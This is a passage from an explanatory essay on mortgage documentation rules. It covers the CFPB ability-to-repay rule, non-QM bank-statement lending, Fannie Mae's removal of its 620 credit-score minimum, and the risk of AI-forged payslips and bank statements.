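| Extra interest over five years | \$1,700 to \$2,600 per loan |
| Fixed-rate loans that disappeared | 15% |
| Fixed-rate loans that moved below the cap | 20% |
| Share arranged by brokers and other third parties | Down about 30 percentage points |

Some borrowers got under the cap by switching to adjustable-rate loans, which start with lower payments. When DeFusco and colleagues include those loans, the share of loans that disappeared falls to 10 percent and the share that moved below the cap rises to about a third. So part of the apparent reduction in risk came from borrowers exchanging one risk for another.

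They estimated that if the cap had applied to every mortgage before the crisis, the share of 2007 and 2008 loans that defaulted within five years would have fallen by only about 0.2 percentage points. Default rates were as high as 24 percent among 2007 loans.

This estimate covers only the cap, not the duty to verify. It uses debt-to-income ratios from 2005 to 2008, many of them based on unchecked incomes, and false incomes weaken the link between the ratio and default. DeFusco and colleagues also assume that this link would have stayed the same under the new rule. They call this a strong assumption, and it is the one Lucas warned against. Even so, the ratio was a weak predictor of default in the 1990s, when lenders did verify income, so a better estimate for the cap might still be small.

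Verification could have had a much larger effect. If it had eliminated the entire unexplained gap in delinquency between low- and full-documentation loans at the bank that Jiang and colleagues studied, the bank's overall delinquency rate would have been roughly 3 to 7 percentage points lower. This is an upper limit, because full documents would not have revealed everything that made these borrowers riskier, and it comes from one unusual lender.

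Nobody can measure the benefit of the CFPB's mortgage rule directly from the years around 2014, because lenders had already gone back to checking borrowers' finances. The CFPB estimated that 8 percent of loans from 1997 to 2003 would have failed the rule in every way, but almost no loans from 2011 would have. National Mortgage News' *CFPB mortgage rule didn't cost industry much, agency says* reports that the rule effectively eliminated loans with little or no documentation. More likely, the crash eliminated them and the rule stopped them from returning.

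### What the rule cost the self-employed

The CFPB's assessment found little sign that the rule hurts people with good incomes and untidy records. Mortgage News Daily's *CFPB* reports that approval rates fell by only 2 percentage points among self-employed applicants with moderate debts who could not get a loan through Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. However, lenders told the CFPB that the rules for documenting these applicants' incomes were difficult to follow.

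Analysts at the Housing Finance Policy Center disagreed. In Inside Mortgage Finance's *ATR Rule Limiting Loans to Self-Employed Borrowers* (2019), they said the market was not adequately meeting the needs of self-employed households, which were about 8.5 percent of all households in 2016.

Approval rates can't settle the dispute because they leave out people who never apply, just as a lender's default model leaves out refused applicants. Suppose 100 self-employed people apply before the rule and 80 get a loan. Afterwards, 30 of them expect to be refused and don't apply, and 55 of the remaining 70 are approved. The approval rate falls from 80 to 79 percent, but the number of loans falls by almost a third.

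The burden of verifying income is easier to judge for wage earners, who could usually have produced payslips. Ambrose and colleagues found that wage earners accounted for most of the added risk in low-documentation loans.

### Modelling behaviour instead of correlations

A different approach is to estimate how people make decisions and calculate what they would do under the new rule. Suppose that an applicant gains \$5,000 from a loan obtained with a false income, loses \$10,000 if caught, and faces a check with probability $q$. Lying pays on average if

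$$5{,}000\,(1-q) > 10{,}000\,q,$$

that is, if the lender checks fewer than a third of applications. Reducing the checks from all applications to half would leave every such applicant honest, so the records would show no harm. Reducing them to a quarter would make lying worthwhile for all of them. A default model fitted to the old records has no way to predict this change.

The calculation also suggests that a lender could save money by checking only a random 40 percent of applications, as long as applicants believe the checks happen. In practice, applicants have different amounts at stake and some checks miss lies, so the number of false incomes would rise gradually as the lender checked fewer applications.

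This approach's answers depend on assumptions about behaviour, which are easy to get wrong. Before the ability-to-repay rule took effect, the CFPB estimated that legal liability would add 0.03 to 0.10 percentage points to interest rates, which is close to the increase DeFusco and colleagues found. But the CFPB expected few borrowers to lose access to credit, and lending fell about ten times as much as borrowers' usual sensitivity to interest rates would imply.

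DeFusco and colleagues think much of the fall came from lenders that relied on brokers. These lenders have to trust the broker's paperwork, so unlike lenders that collect their own documents, they can't be sure they have complied with the rule and may decide the loans aren't worth the risk. The large fall in brokers' share of these loans supports this explanation, though the data don't identify individual lenders. The CFPB seems to have estimated the rule's cost to a lender reasonably well without foreseeing how that cost would change lenders' relationships with brokers.

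### Mortgage documentation in 2025 and 2026

Many self-employed borrowers now get non-QM loans, which fall outside the qualified-mortgage definition. For a bank-statement loan, the lender infers income from deposits, usually over one or two years. For a profit-and-loss loan, it relies on a statement of the borrower's business earnings, often from an accountant. These loans differ from stated-income loans because the lender examines a record, but deposits and profits are harder to interpret than a salary. For example, a transfer between the borrower's own accounts can look like income.

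Bank of America estimated non-QM lending at \$108 billion in 2025 and forecast \$175 billion for 2026 (Nunes, 2026, *Non-QM originations set to reach \$175B in 2026*). In National Mortgage Professional's *Non-QM Comes Of Age As Credit Drives Growth*, an executive at the lender Newfi put the 2025 figure at about \$150 billion, out of roughly \$2 trillion in total mortgage lending. Those estimates imply that non-QM loans made up 5 to 8 percent of mortgage lending. Loans with alternative documentation made up a smaller share, because the non-QM category also includes interest-only loans and loans to landlords based on expected rent.

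The gap in performance between fully documented loans and those with other documentation has widened recently. The data firm dv01 tracks "impairments", broadly loans on which the borrower has fallen behind. Its *Performance Report* (April 2026) found that impairments were rising among bank-statement and profit-and-loss loans but had hardly changed among fully documented ones. In May, dv01 reported that impairments on fully documented non-QM loans had fallen by more than a percentage point since the start of the year, while bank-statement loans continued to get worse.

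*Non-QM RMBS reaches $78B despite rising impairments* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that the overall impairment rate had reached 6.27 percent by August, after rising in 10 of the previous 13 months, and that lenders were easing their guidelines to reach more borrowers. Lenders quoted in *Lenders Comfortable With Non-QM Performance* (Dohnert, 2026) expect non-QM loans to hold up in the long run.

Some of this resembles the years before 2008. Venable's summary of the CFPB assessment describes early non-QM loans as mostly low-documentation loans to the self-employed, with debt ratios and down payments similar to those of qualified mortgages. Lenders are now relaxing their terms after several years of growth. The widening gap could reflect adverse selection, exaggerated incomes, or a worse year for small businesses than for salaried workers. A bad year would raise defaults even among borrowers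 whose lenders had checked everything. Comparing self-employed borrowers who provided full documents with those who provided alternative ones, using loans from the same places and vintage, would help separate these explanations.

This market is also much smaller than the one before 2008, when subprime and Alt-A loans reached nearly 40 percent of new lending, so losses on bank-statement loans alone are less likely to move national house prices.

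Federal policy is moving towards lighter rules. An executive order in March 2026 told the CFPB to consider adapting the ability-to-repay and qualified-mortgage requirements for smaller banks. The order, as quoted in Mondaq's *CFPB Issues RFI On TRID Rule, Rescission And Reverse Mortgages* (2026), mentions broader legal protection for loans that banks keep. Retention would then partly replace regulation. This is reasonable if the danger is that banks pass on loans they know to be bad, but less so if the banks trust a forecast that is wrong.

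In its July agenda, the CFPB listed its review of these requirements at the stage before any proposed rule and said it expected activity in August. National Law Review's *CFPB’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) advises treating such dates as approximate.

### The end of the 620 minimum

Fannie Mae's automated system, Desktop Underwriter, used to require a credit score of at least 620, or an average of 620 for joint borrowers. According to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score for loans* (2025), Fannie Mae dropped this minimum for loan files created on or after November 16, 2025. The system now relies on its own analysis of risk factors instead. National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025) reports that Freddie Mac made a similar change earlier.

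Fannie Mae's minimum credit score kept most borrowers below 620 out of its underwriting system's recent loan records. Now that the minimum is gone, the system's forecasts for these borrowers have to rely on older loans, loans from other programs or the pattern among borrowers with higher scores. *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* (Mortgage Professional America, 2025) reports that the federal housing regulator, Bill Pulte, called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting". He may be right, since the system still examines applicants' credit histories and can refuse those with weak ones.

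Such a change also reaches most of the market at once. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) point out that lenders formally set their own standards, but Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and federal policy heavily shape them in practice. Fannie Mae could have first removed the minimum for a random tenth of applications and compared the results. Applying the change to everyone on one date also ends the cutoff that let researchers compare nearly identical borrowers on either side of 620.

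When a lender sells a loan to Fannie Mae, it guarantees certain facts about the loan and may have to buy it back if they are wrong. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) also extends relief from this obligation to cover certain non-mortgage debts that the borrower did not disclose. The relief makes selling loans more predictable for lenders but gives them less reason to look for those debts.

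### False documents made with AI

Requiring lenders to collect documents works only while documents are hard to fake. Regions Bank's *AI mortgage scams* warns that AI tools can now produce convincing payslips, tax forms and bank statements, with consistent logos, balances and transactions.

The evidence that people can forge documents with AI is better than the evidence of how often they do it to get mortgages. The CU Times (2024) reports that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, saw more reports of suspected deepfakes from 2023, but the examples it gives are false identity documents such as driver's licenses. National Mortgage News' *Mortgage fraud case shows AI's fake document risk* describes a federal case in Florida in which a woman made false payslips using the names of real businesses. Lenders missed the fraud and made the loans. The case details do not establish that she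 used AI, and people forged documents without it before 2008.

If payslips become easy to forge, they could become as unreliable as stated income did. A model fitted to loans with genuine payslips would treat a forged \$6,000 salary as a real one, and the loan files would look fully documented. Lenders can reduce this risk by getting the figures directly from an employer, a bank or the tax authorities, so that the applicant never handles the evidence.
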